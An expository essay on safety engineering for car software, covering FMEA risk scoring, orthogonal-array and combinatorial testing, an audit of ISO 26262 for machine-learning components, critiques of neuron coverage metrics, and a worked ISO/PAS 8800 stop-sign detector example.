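The score runs from 1 to 1,000. The outdated position ranks first, with 10 × 4 × 7 = 280. The flipped bit, which makes the car accelerate unasked, gets 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. The false alarm, which makes the car respond slowly and turns on a light, gets 5 × 8 × 4 = 160, so the two are equally urgent by this measure.

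Quality Digest (2020) gave a similar example from manufacturing, with scores of 10, 8, 3 for one defect and 3, 8, 10 for another. Both have an RPN of 240, but only the first defect can kill the customer. The scores are ranks, and a severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 5 in any measurable sense, so multiplying them gives a number without a clear meaning. Companies knew about the problem and gave attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. AIAG (2008) had already suggested in its manual that teams shouldn't use the RPN as their main measure of risk.

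The joint handbook of 2019 replaced the RPN with an *action priority* (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection, to get a priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must improve the safeguards or justify leaving them unchanged. If it is low, the team may leave them alone. The handbook recommends that management also review any case with a severity of 9 or 10 and a high or medium priority. In the pedal table, the flipped bit now ranks above the false alarm.

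The new table doesn't improve the scores themselves. Occurrence is the weakest of the three for software, since mistakes in code have no failure rate of their own. But a team can measure how often a trigger, such as a late message, occurs on a test car. The 4 in the second row can be based on such data, while the 8 in the third depends on a guess about how badly someone has chosen a tolerance.

### Nine runs instead of 81

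The second part of the framework addresses the remaining gaps. Some causes in an FMEA suggest conditions to vary in a system test. For example, messages arrive late when the processor is busy, so processor load is worth varying. In designed experiments, each condition is called a *factor* and each of its settings is called a *level*.

Suppose the team picks four factors for the pedal module with three levels each. Testing every combination would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 runs. If each run means cooling or heating the ECU and waiting for the temperature to settle, that could take weeks. Taguchi's methods use *orthogonal arrays*, tables of runs in which every pair of levels from any two factors appears equally often. The array for four factors at three levels has nine runs, hence its name, L9:

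| Run | Supply voltage | Temperature | Processor load | Pedal movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 V | −40 °C | 30% | slow press |
| 2 | 9 V | 20 °C | 60% | fast press |
| 3 | 9 V | 85 °C | 90% | sudden release |
| 4 | 12 V | −40 °C | 60% | sudden release |
| 5 | 12 V | 20 °C | 90% | slow press |
| 6 | 12 V | 85 °C | 30% | fast press |
| 7 | 16 V | −40 °C | 90% | fast press |
| 8 | 16 V | 20 °C | 30% | sudden release |
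| 9 | 16 V | 85 °C | 60% | slow press |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 54. Each run covers six of these combinations, so covering all 54 takes at least nine runs. L9 needs only nine because it covers each combination exactly once.

Taguchi was mainly interested in measured performance, and he wanted engineers to find designs whose performance varies little under conditions they can't control. Suppose the team measures how long the module takes to respond. To see the effect of processor load, it compares the average of runs 3, 5 and 7, where the load is 90 percent, with that of runs 1, 6 and 8, where it is 30 percent. Each group contains every voltage, temperature and pedal movement once, so their effects cancel out.

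However, they cancel only if the effects simply add together. Nine results allow eight independent comparisons, and each three-level factor uses two, so four factors use all eight, leaving none to estimate *interactions*, where one factor changes the effect of another. If load slows the module only when the ECU is hot, the experiment will mix that effect into the averages for other factors.

Software failures are often of this kind. A bug usually makes the function fail only when certain conditions occur together, rather than adding a little delay under every condition. The array's usefulness for finding bugs therefore depends on which combinations it contains. L9 contains every combination of levels for any two factors. Any three factors have 27 combinations, and nine runs can cover at most nine of them, so two thirds go untested.

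L9 misses some three-way combinations, such as 9 volts, −40 °C and 90 percent load. Run 1 combines the low voltage with the cold, run 3 combines it with the high load, and run 7 combines the cold with the high load, but no run has all three. In a petrol car, these conditions occur together on an ordinary winter morning, when the starter motor lowers the battery voltage just as the ECU is busy starting up. A team that thinks of this case can add it as a tenth run. To cover every combination of levels for any three factors, an array with 27 runs is enough, a third of the full 81.

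### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether nine runs are enough depends on how many conditions it usually takes to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions, and a test of all pairs will find it. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied how many conditions failures need by analysing 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and comparing them with earlier studies.

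The results for medical devices are the most encouraging for a nine-run array. These devices run small to medium embedded systems, with perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 lines of code. American regulators recorded 342 recalls of software-controlled devices over 15 years, and 109 of the records had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97 percent of those flaws. Only three of the failures required more than two conditions, and the most complex required four.

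The results looked worse for other software. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, a little over 70 percent of failures needed only one or two conditions, and some may have needed as many as six. For the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs found more than 80 percent of two classes of planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, therefore says on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that testing pairs isn't enough, and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. In later work, NIST has still not found a failure that needed more than six.

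Covering four factors at a time takes more tests, though far fewer than testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10^20 possible combinations of all its inputs and 48,450,000 combinations of four values. Each test covers 4,845 of the four-value combinations, so at least 10,000 tests are needed, and in practice about 20,000 would be enough. A computer can run that many on simulated hardware, but it is too many to run in a climate chamber.

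A likely reason that few bugs need many conditions to trigger them is that programmers seldom nest many "if" statements. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device failure that occurred when the altitude setting was zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Faulty code like this can sit inside two nested "if" statements and run only if both conditions hold.

Four MC/DC tests and four tests that cover all pairs catch different mistakes in the torque decision *A and (B or C)*, which limits torque when the car is in gear (A) and either the channels disagree (B) or the reading is too old (C). The MC/DC tests failed to reveal a missing pair of brackets. The all-pairs tests are one with all three conditions false, and three with exactly two of them true. One of these reveals the missing brackets because the car is out of gear and the reading is too old, and the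 mistake depends on only those two conditions. But the same four tests would pass a program that ignored B and C and limited torque whenever the car was in gear. That mistake depends on all three conditions: it shows only when A is true and both B and C are false, a case that the MC/DC tests include.

Both the method and the data behind it have limits that matter for cars. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for real-time software, where a failure can depend on the order of events. L9 covers whether the driver released the pedal before or after the voltage dropped only if the tester makes order a factor. The tester also has to divide continuous quantities such as voltage into a few equivalence classes, and a fault that appears only between 10.1 and 10.3 volts would escape all nine runs. Error reports exist only for failures that somebody noticed and could explain.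 More than two thirds of the medical recalls lacked the necessary detail, and those may well have been the harder cases. An early NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the data "certainly not conclusive".

### A five-page paper with one case study

The published evidence for the framework is thin. The SAE paper is five pages long and has one case study, on a module that the abstract doesn't identify. The abstract reports no results from it, such as how many missing requirements the FMEA found, how many failures the experiments revealed, or how many rounds of redesign the team avoided. One case study also can't show that the framework reduces repeated work, because that would require comparing it with an ordinary process on similar modules.

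The diagnosis is also somewhat overstated. A company that follows Part 6 of ISO 26262 tests the integrated units and the complete embedded software as well as the individual units. Pandey and colleagues seem to have been aware of this. A second abstract under the same paper number, titled *Software Robustness Verification Framework (SRVF)*, describes the usual process as repeated testing at unit level, with simulated and real hardware, and in the integrated system. It doesn't mention Taguchi. The main criticism in this version is that teams repeat the test cycle too often, which is more plausible than the claim that they test only units.

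The case for combining the methods doesn't depend on this paper, though. An FMEA is weak on combinations because each row usually starts from a single failure. A designed experiment tests combinations well, but only of the factors someone has chosen, and the FMEA is a reasonable place to look for those factors. Neither method supplies a condition that nobody thought of, so if the team never considered electromagnetic interference, it will probably be missing from both the FMEA table and the experimental array.

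### Both methods on a neural network

VDA counts AI models among the software its guide covers, and much of an FMEA carries over to an ML component. A pedestrian detector can miss a person, report one who isn't there, or produce its output too late. Engineers can trace each failure's effect on the car and ask what would detect the failure, without knowing anything about the network's weights. If the test examples resemble what the car will encounter, the occurrence score may even be easier to fill in than for hand-written code, because engineers measure a network's error rate anyway.

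The column for causes is harder to fill in usefully for a neural network. A programmer can fix "tolerance too tight near rest", but "the network misjudged this image" doesn't point to a specific change, and retraining may cause new failures that add rows to the table. VDA's warning about unspecified states also matters more here, because nearly all of the input space is unspecified for a network that recognises pedestrians.

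Factors and levels carry over well to a network that takes a handful of measured quantities, such as a temperature and a current, but not to one that takes the pixels of a camera image. Even the small grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 factors with 256 levels each. Covering every pair of levels would take at least 256 × 256 = 65,536 images, and nearly all of them would look like noise. Testers instead have to choose factors that describe the scene, such as weather and lighting. NIST also proposes measuring what share of such combinations a data set contains, which can expose a gap in the training or test data before anyone runs the network.

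Scene factors leave out most of what is in an image. If the pedal module passes a run at 9 volts and −40 °C, the tester can reasonably expect it to pass the same run again. But a network that recognises one pedestrian at dusk in the rain may miss another who is wearing a different coat. Each row of the array therefore represents a population of images, so the tester has to estimate an error rate for it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the tester needs about 300 images without a mistake. That makes 2,700 images for nine rows and 24,300 for all 81 combinations.

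Each of those images also needs a known correct answer. NIST's *Our Research Program* points out that combinatorial methods can find some faults without one. But to count a detector's mistakes, people have to label the images or stage the scenes themselves.

The figure of six conditions doesn't carry over either. It comes from hand-written programs, where a branch usually depends on a few conditions. A network that classifies images combines thousands of pixel values in weighted sums, and nothing limits a failure to six of them. Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2004 that other classes of software would need their own studies. For networks, such a study would count how many scene factors, rather than program inputs, combine to cause a failure.

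## An audit of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and the attempt to measure test coverage in neural networks

ISO wrote Part 6 with hand-written programs in mind. In August 2018, four months before the current edition appeared, Salay and Czarnecki published an audit of the software requirements in the 2011 edition to establish which ones still work when the component is a trained model. They judged how far each requirement applies, proposed changes to those that fit badly, and added new ones where they found gaps. The audit covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer, and assumes that engineers use ML only for individual components and program the rest of the system.

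### Two obstacles

One obstacle is the lack of a complete specification. The requirement "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is incomplete because nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian.

The other obstacle is that nobody can read a neural network's implementation, because its weights are not labeled with anything familiar. Some other trained models are readable. For example, a reviewer can follow a Bayesian network for weather prediction, a model made of linked probabilities, because its nodes stand for things such as temperature or the type of precipitation.

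The two obstacles hinder different tasks, review and testing. If a pedestrian classifier were readable, a reviewer could spot bad logic in it even without a specification, because the reviewer knows what a pedestrian looks like. A tester with a specification can check an unreadable model from its inputs and outputs.

Salay and Czarnecki therefore want engineers to decide at the start of the project whether they can specify a safety requirement completely. If they can, they have to program it. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" qualifies, because lidar or radar with ordinary signal processing can meet it. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, a programmed obstacle detector is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that can't avoid a collision and has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

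### How much of Part 6 survives

Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in the 2011 edition. Their earlier paper with Queiroz, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counts 75. Neither work explains the difference, but the totals match if the earlier count left out the eight coding guidelines. Of the remaining groups in the 2018 list, the six that concern software units add up to 34, which is also the earlier paper's figure for unit-level methods.

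To measure the damage, Salay and Czarnecki compute a score for each ASIL:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all the methods *m* of one type, either verification (reviews and analyses) or testing. *R(m, a)* is 2 if ISO highly recommends the method at ASIL *a*, 1 if ISO recommends it, and 0 if ISO makes no recommendation. *C(m)* is 1 if engineers can still use the method under a given condition, such as a missing specification, and 0 if they can't. The score is therefore the share of recommended methods that engineers can still use, with the highly recommended ones counting double.

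The audit's appendix reprints one table of ratings, for mechanisms that handle errors, and it is enough to try out the formula:

| Mechanism | R at ASIL A | R at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Static recovery | 1 | 1 |
| Graceful degradation | 1 | 2 |
| Independent parallel redundancy | 0 | 2 |
| Correcting codes for data | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 |

Salay and Czarnecki consider all four usable with an ML component, so the score is 6/6 = 1 at ASIL D. If a company can't train a second, different network to run in parallel, it loses the redundancy, and the score at ASIL D drops to (1 + 2 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67. At ASIL A the score stays at 3/3 = 1, because ISO didn't recommend redundancy at that level.

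The published scores for verification and testing are averages over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Complete specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, only about half of the testing methods and half of the verification methods can be used. If there is a specification but the model is unreadable, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but three quarters of the verification methods do not, including walk-throughs and inspections.

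A network that recognises pedestrians has both problems. The table has no row for that combination, but the two existing rows limit what its scores can be. If a method still works under both problems only when it works under each separately, the testing score must lie between 0.49 and 0.52, because the missing specification removes 0.48 and the unreadable model at most another 0.03. The verification score can't exceed 0.26 and might be close to zero. So a company with such a network can still do about half of the testing, but has to find a replacement for most of the reviewing.

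These figures measure how much of the standard's text still applies, not how much safety is lost, because a method counts equally whether it finds many faults or hardly any. Salay and Czarnecki don't list the individual values of C(m) behind the scores, so a reader can check the formula but not the result. The scores are for the 2011 text, and ISO rearranged several tables in the second edition.

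The 2017 paper took a simpler approach, sorting the 34 unit-level methods into those that work unchanged, those that need adapting and those that don't apply. About 40 percent didn't apply, such as the rule against using a variable name twice, which has no meaning for a network. The paper advised ISO to state the purpose of each method. The variable-name rule is meant to make programs clearer to readers, so ISO could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let engineers choose them. That would remove the bias towards code, but assessors would have to decide which techniques count as accepted in a young field.

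### Specifying part of a pedestrian

Where engineers can't write a complete specification, Salay and Czarnecki require the strongest partial one they can manage, together with a specification for the data. A partial specification is a formal rule that every pair of input and output must satisfy, including inputs that nobody has collected. If *F(I)* is the classifier's answer to image *I*, the main kinds are:

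- A *necessary condition* must hold whenever F(I) is "yes". A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so the classifier must not call anything taller a pedestrian. (The 2017 paper put the limit at 9 feet.)
- A *sufficient condition* guarantees that F(I) is "yes". A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs in the right places is a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair is one too, but doesn't meet this condition.
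- An *invariant* is a change *g* to the image that must leave the answer alone, so that F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right is an invariant, and so is adding snow.

During training, engineers can penalise the network for breaking such rules. On the road, the car can fall back on a rule when the network is unsure. For example, if the network detects a pedestrian with low confidence, the car can treat the object as a pedestrian as long as it is under 8 feet tall. That rule would make the car stop for litter bins if it applied to every object, but it is a reasonable precaution for a few doubtful ones.

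Invariants are especially useful to testers because they reduce the need for labelled data. A tester can have an image generator add snow to a photograph of a stop sign, then compare the network's answers for the two images. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong.

But partial specifications leave gaps. A classifier that outputs "no" for every image satisfies the height limit and every invariant. Only the sufficient condition rules it out, and that condition is the hardest to check, because checking it requires a program that can recognise legs and heads. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, in which the rule describes a concept that nobody can specify, using other concepts that nobody can specify either. Someone also has to decide how much snow the snow rule covers, because its formula sets no limit and no detector could classify a sign correctly under enough snow.

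The specification for the data is meant to make up for some of this. It has to ensure that the examples cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples of riskier situations so that the network makes fewer mistakes in them. Engineers then check the collected images against these requirements, and any test they add later must meet them too.

Under Part 6, unit tests should demonstrate the specified functionality, so every failed test is serious, yet neural networks normally fail some. In their audit, Salay and Czarnecki accept failures up to a maximum error rate that depends on the safety requirement and its ASIL. They also want engineers to analyse why a test passed, because a network can be right for the wrong reason, for example by responding to the pavement and not the person on it. This is sensible, but it runs into the second obstacle again because it requires some insight into the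 network.

### ISO's own gap analysis

ISO has since published its own comparison in ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), where the seven-page Annex C covers the gaps in ISO 26262 for ML. The annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance but contains no requirements. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. The document concentrates instead on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

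Annex F, three pages long and also informative, is about identifying the software units in a system based on neural networks. The choice of unit matters because engineers applying Part 6 specify, review and test software unit by unit. If they count a whole network as one unit, they can test it against whatever requirements exist for its output. If they count each layer as a unit, they need a requirement for each layer, but nobody knows what, for example, the fourth layer of a pedestrian detector should compute.

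The problem is worst when a single network does everything from reading the camera to steering. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommended that ISO not encourage this design. Parts with distinct functions may form inside such a network during training, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them, so that the safety argument for the old parts no longer applies.

### Counting active neurons

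Reviewers disagreed in 2018 about whether structural coverage could apply to machine learning. Borg and colleagues listed it with code inspection among the practices in Part 6 that can't apply to ML components. Salay and Czarnecki agreed that the standard's measures are designed for code, but thought similar ones could serve the same purpose for neural networks. They pointed to two new proposals: neuron coverage and a version of MC/DC for networks. Researchers have since examined both, which makes structural coverage one of the few methods from the audit whose transfer to neural networks has a track record.

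Neuron coverage comes from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, which describes a testing tool of that name. The program that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so ordinary code coverage is useless. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100 percent of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. They call a neuron *activated* by an input if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as zero. Neuron coverage is then

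(number of neurons that at least one test activates) / (number of all neurons).

A small network from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, makes this concrete. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The neurons use the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

- a1 = ReLU(4x + y), a2 = ReLU(−2y), a3 = ReLU(−x + y)
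- b1 = ReLU(2·a1 − 7·a2 + a3), b2 = ReLU(3·a1 + 6·a2 − 5·a3), b3 = ReLU(−a1 + 4·a2 + 9·a3)

With a threshold of zero, two tests give these outputs:

| Test (x, y) | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 | Activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 of 6 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 3 of 6 |

The first test alone gives a coverage of 4/6, or 67 percent. Together the two tests activate all six neurons, so coverage is 100 percent. But they reach only two of the twelve regions into which the network divides the plane of possible inputs. Each region has a different pattern of active and inactive neurons, and a ReLU network computes a single linear formula for each pattern. Coverage also depends on the threshold. If the tester had set it at 5, the same tests would have covered only b2 and b3, or 33 percent.

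Pei and colleagues argued that random tests rarely produce unusual combinations, such as a face with a red nose, and that testers should search for inputs that activate new neurons. Their tool does this for several networks trained for the same task. If the networks disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the images. They ran it on fifteen networks with a total of 132,057 neurons and found thousands of errors, averaging about one per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left in one picture but steered right, into the guard rail, in a slightly darker version.

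However, the tool searches for disagreement and for new neurons to activate at the same time, so its success doesn't show that it found the errors because of neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues note that high coverage alone may not produce many errors.

### MC/DC for a network

Sun and colleagues thought neuron coverage was too weak because a few ordinary inputs can bring it to 100 percent, so they designed a counterpart to MC/DC. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their criterion closest to MC/DC is *sign-sign coverage*, which counts a neuron as on if its weighted sum is zero or more, and off otherwise. To cover a neuron a1 and a neuron b1 in the next layer, a tester needs two inputs between which both a1 and b1 change state while the other neurons in a1's layer do not.

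The example uses the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). From the first input to the second, a1 switches off, while a2 stays on and a3 stays off. The weighted sum in b1 falls from 0.8 to −14, so b1 switches off and the neuron pair (a1, b1) is covered.

However, it was the change in a2 that switched b1 off, not the change in a1. Neuron a2 stays on, but its output rises from 0 to 2, and with its weight of −7 it accounts for the whole −14. If only a1 had changed, the sum in b1 would have fallen to exactly zero, and b1 would still count as on. The problem arises because a neuron can stay on while its output changes by any amount, whereas a condition in code is either true or false. In MC/DC, if the other conditions keep their values, the one that changed must be responsible for the new outcome.

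Sun and colleagues recognise that whether neurons are on or off doesn't capture everything a network does, and add three criteria, some based on how far a value changes. These criteria take more work to apply, and testers have to decide what counts as a significant change. The number of targets also grows quickly, since two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also objects that criteria of this kind assume a fully connected network in which signals only travel forwards, and don't extend to recurrent or attention networks.

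Other researchers refined neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several variants. One divides each neuron's output range in training into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The largest early study had discouraging results. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, started with 25 networks of various designs that classified handwritten digits or small photographs. They attacked each network with three methods that make small, deliberate changes to an image to cause a mistake. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the altered images from one method, which gave them 100 networks including the originals.

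For every network, they computed eight coverage measures, two measures of robustness against such attacks, and fifteen further measures of the attacks and defences. They compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is +1 if the network with higher coverage is always more robust, −1 if it is always less robust, and near zero if there is no pattern. They found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that raising coverage doesn't help make a network more robust.

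This result is strong evidence that testing and retraining a network for high coverage does not make it more resistant to attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether a test set with high coverage finds more faults in a given network. The result also concerns deliberately altered images, and car makers have to worry at least as much about fog.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Harel and colleagues, which found that increasing neuron coverage can produce less natural images and that coverage can correlate negatively with fault detection. For a car maker, this conflicts with the audit's rule that additional tests must meet the data requirements, because an image that activates the last few uncovered neurons but could never come from a car's camera doesn't meet them.

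*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses the analogy with code. It assumes that covering more statements makes finding problems in a program more likely, and that neuron activity should likewise show whether the inputs have covered all possible cases. The six-neuron network is a counterexample to the second assumption, because inputs can activate all its neurons and still miss ten of its twelve regions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, cites tools that use coverage to generate tests, such as DeepHunter, and studies of whether coverage is related to a model's quality.

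Kim and colleagues examined one of the most ambitious measures, *neural coverage*, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has no threshold and measures how widely the outputs of each layer's neurons spread and how they vary together, then adds up the results for all layers.

Their first objection is that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any input that would reduce the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the small values come first and 100 if they come last.

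Kim and colleagues computed the score for three networks on two image collections, shuffling the images 20 times to see how much their order affected it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84 to 4.22 percent, depending on the network. On ImageNet, which is larger and more varied, they differed by 7.46 to 10.42 percent. The last layer accounted for more than 89 percent of the score in every case, so the measure barely reflects the rest of the network.

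Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a good measure must rank the original test images above a smaller set of images, which they had altered to bring the network close to the point where its answer would change. Only neural coverage ranked the sets that way, which they took as evidence in its favour. Kim and colleagues checked the assumption with 101 faulty versions of a network, each containing an imitation of a mistake that developers make. The original images exposed 44 of the faulty versions and the altered ones exposed 46. This difference is too small to prove that the altered images are better, but the result undermines the assumed ranking and with it part of the case for neural coverage.

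### Why a branch is not like a neuron

A programmer adds a branch to the pedal module to make it behave differently in some situation. If the tests never take the branch that limits torque, they will miss any mistake in those lines, but the team will know which code to examine. Once a test does take the branch, the result is evidence about other inputs too, because the programmer meant to treat a whole class of readings alike.

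Low neuron coverage is useful as a warning that the tests haven't exercised part of the network. In the six-neuron network, the test (0, 1) leaves a2 off, so a2 outputs zero. Replacing its outgoing weights of −7, 6 and 4 with any other numbers wouldn't change the test's result.

The team learns much less from high coverage. Nobody wrote a requirement for a2, so when it stays off, the team doesn't know which situation is missing from the tests. When it comes on, nobody knows whether it should have, or what the answer should be. Most importantly, nobody decided that all the images that activate a neuron should be treated the same way. One may show a pedestrian at dusk and another a tree, and a right answer for the first is no evidence about the second. Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a network's outputs being continuous, whereas code consists of discrete, well-defined units.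 A threshold creates units that can be counted, but the tester chooses their boundaries.

Defenders of coverage reply that critics hold networks to a standard that code doesn't meet either. Full MC/DC can miss an error as simple as a missing pair of brackets. Sun and colleagues concede that it's debatable how far coverage ensures correct behaviour, but point out that it increases confidence and that safety standards use it anyway. Even Kim and colleagues note that studies of ordinary software haven't conclusively shown that stricter criteria find more faults. Developers can also use coverage to compare test sets and inspect what happens inside a network. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this that reports six coverage measures.

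The reply is a convincing defence of using coverage to generate tests or find neglected parts of a network. But it doesn't justify treating high coverage as evidence that a car maker has tested enough, because two inputs can bring a network to 100 percent. Kim and colleagues still want to keep coverage targets, because developers understand them and can use them to decide when to stop testing. They recommend judging each measure by how well it responds to a wide range of faults, ideally real ones, but no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet.

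One alternative is to measure coverage of the inputs instead of the neurons. Kim and colleagues describe a method in which a second network compresses each image into a short list of features, and the tester counts how many combinations of feature values the test set contains, much as in all-pairs testing. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It is closer to Salay and Czarnecki's data requirements than to branch coverage, because a gap in coverage indicates a kind of image that the test set lacks.

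## A stop-sign detector taken through ISO/PAS 8800

Engineers can't tell which kinds of image a test set lacks until they have written down which kinds it should contain. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification on AI in road vehicles, requires them to do this. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a network that recognises road signs, from the first requirement to the final tests. The example, which BSI published a month after the specification came out, covers a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, and it leaves out hardware faults.

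### An argument for each project

Without detailed process or product requirements to follow, each project has to build its own *assurance argument*, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Hawkins builds one with five parts, which cover the safety requirements, their translation into terms a network can be tested against, the data, the choice of model and the verification.

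The lifecycle starts with safety requirements from the analysis of the whole vehicle, which ISO leaves to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers refine these safety requirements into requirements on the AI system, collect data, train a model, test it alone and then check it inside the car. According to the summary in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), the company must also monitor the system on the road and reapprove any modified version before releasing it.

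ISO/PAS 8800 requires every refined requirement to trace back to a safety requirement or a possible cause of error, and every data requirement to trace back to a requirement on the AI system. If the system meets a requirement for only some of its inputs, the engineers must tell the team responsible for the vehicle.

Hawkins' AI system has three parts. One prepares the camera image, one draws a box around each sign, and one names the sign in the box. The preparation step can reject an image that is too dark, too noisy, or from a damaged sensor, and the car can then switch to a safe state. This is robustness in the software engineer's sense. The rest of the example is about whether the network gives the right answer for images that pass.

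### From missed signs to missed frames

The vehicle analysis sets how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car is expected to meet over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing a sign. But the camera captures many frames of each sign, so the system architect also has to decide how many frames the detector must get right, and how far from the sign it must do so for the car to stop comfortably on a bad road. Hawkins gives only the three resulting safety requirements (SR), not the acceptable number of misses or the calculation. Two machine-learning requirements (MLR) follow from these safety requirements.

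| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, report none in more than 99% of frames |
| SR3 | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| MLR2 | Do so at all listed levels of weather, lighting, obscuration and damage |

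SR1 limits the share of frames in which the detector misses a sign, but not the share of signs it misses in every frame. At 50 km/h a car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames a second photographs the sign about 170 times. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 5 percent of frames, at random. The chance of missing it in any particular ten frames in a row is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion, so in practice the detector never misses a sign altogether. Now suppose it recognises 95 percent of signs in every frame and never recognises the other 5 percent, perhaps the faded ones. It still meets SR1, but the car drives past one stop sign in twenty.

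Real detectors will be somewhere in between. Whatever makes a sign hard to read in one frame, such as a branch in front of it, is usually still there in the next.

Counting frames also gives some signs more weight than others. A car approaching at 100 km/h takes half as many pictures of a sign as a car at 50 km/h, so the faster approach counts half as much, even though a miss is more dangerous at that speed. A car that queues for a minute near a stop sign adds 1,800 easy frames, as many as ten ordinary approaches. Engineers could avoid both problems by counting signs instead. They might, for instance, count a sign as missed unless the detector has reported it in five successive frames by the time the car is 50 metres away, and limit the share of signs missed. Hawkins' derivation starts from missed signs, so the team would already have the number for such a limit.

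SR2 has the same weakness. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 1 percent produces a false stop sign about every three seconds. If these errors are independent, ignoring any sign that doesn't appear in five consecutive frames reduces false stops to about one in 90,000 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign will probably resemble one in all five frames.

### A score of 0.90

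*Mean average precision* (mAP) combines several kinds of mistake in one number. The calculation starts with how well the detector's box fits the true one, measured by the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 40 pixels square and the detector draws one of the same size ten pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6. A detection counts as correct if the IoU is above a chosen limit, often 0.5.

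*Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the detector finds. The detector attaches a confidence to each detection. If engineers accept less confident detections, recall goes up and precision usually goes down. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is normally the mean of this figure over several classes of object, but MLR1 concerns only stop signs.

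Hawkins notes that someone has to justify why an average precision of 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three safety requirements. It is not enough for SR1. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 signs, never finds the other ten and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, and it never reaches a higher recall, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It meets MLR1 but detects only 90 percent of signs, while SR1 requires 95 percent. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall that the detector reaches, so requiring at least 0.95 would rule out this case. Even then, the engineers would have to check the recall at the confidence threshold that the car uses.

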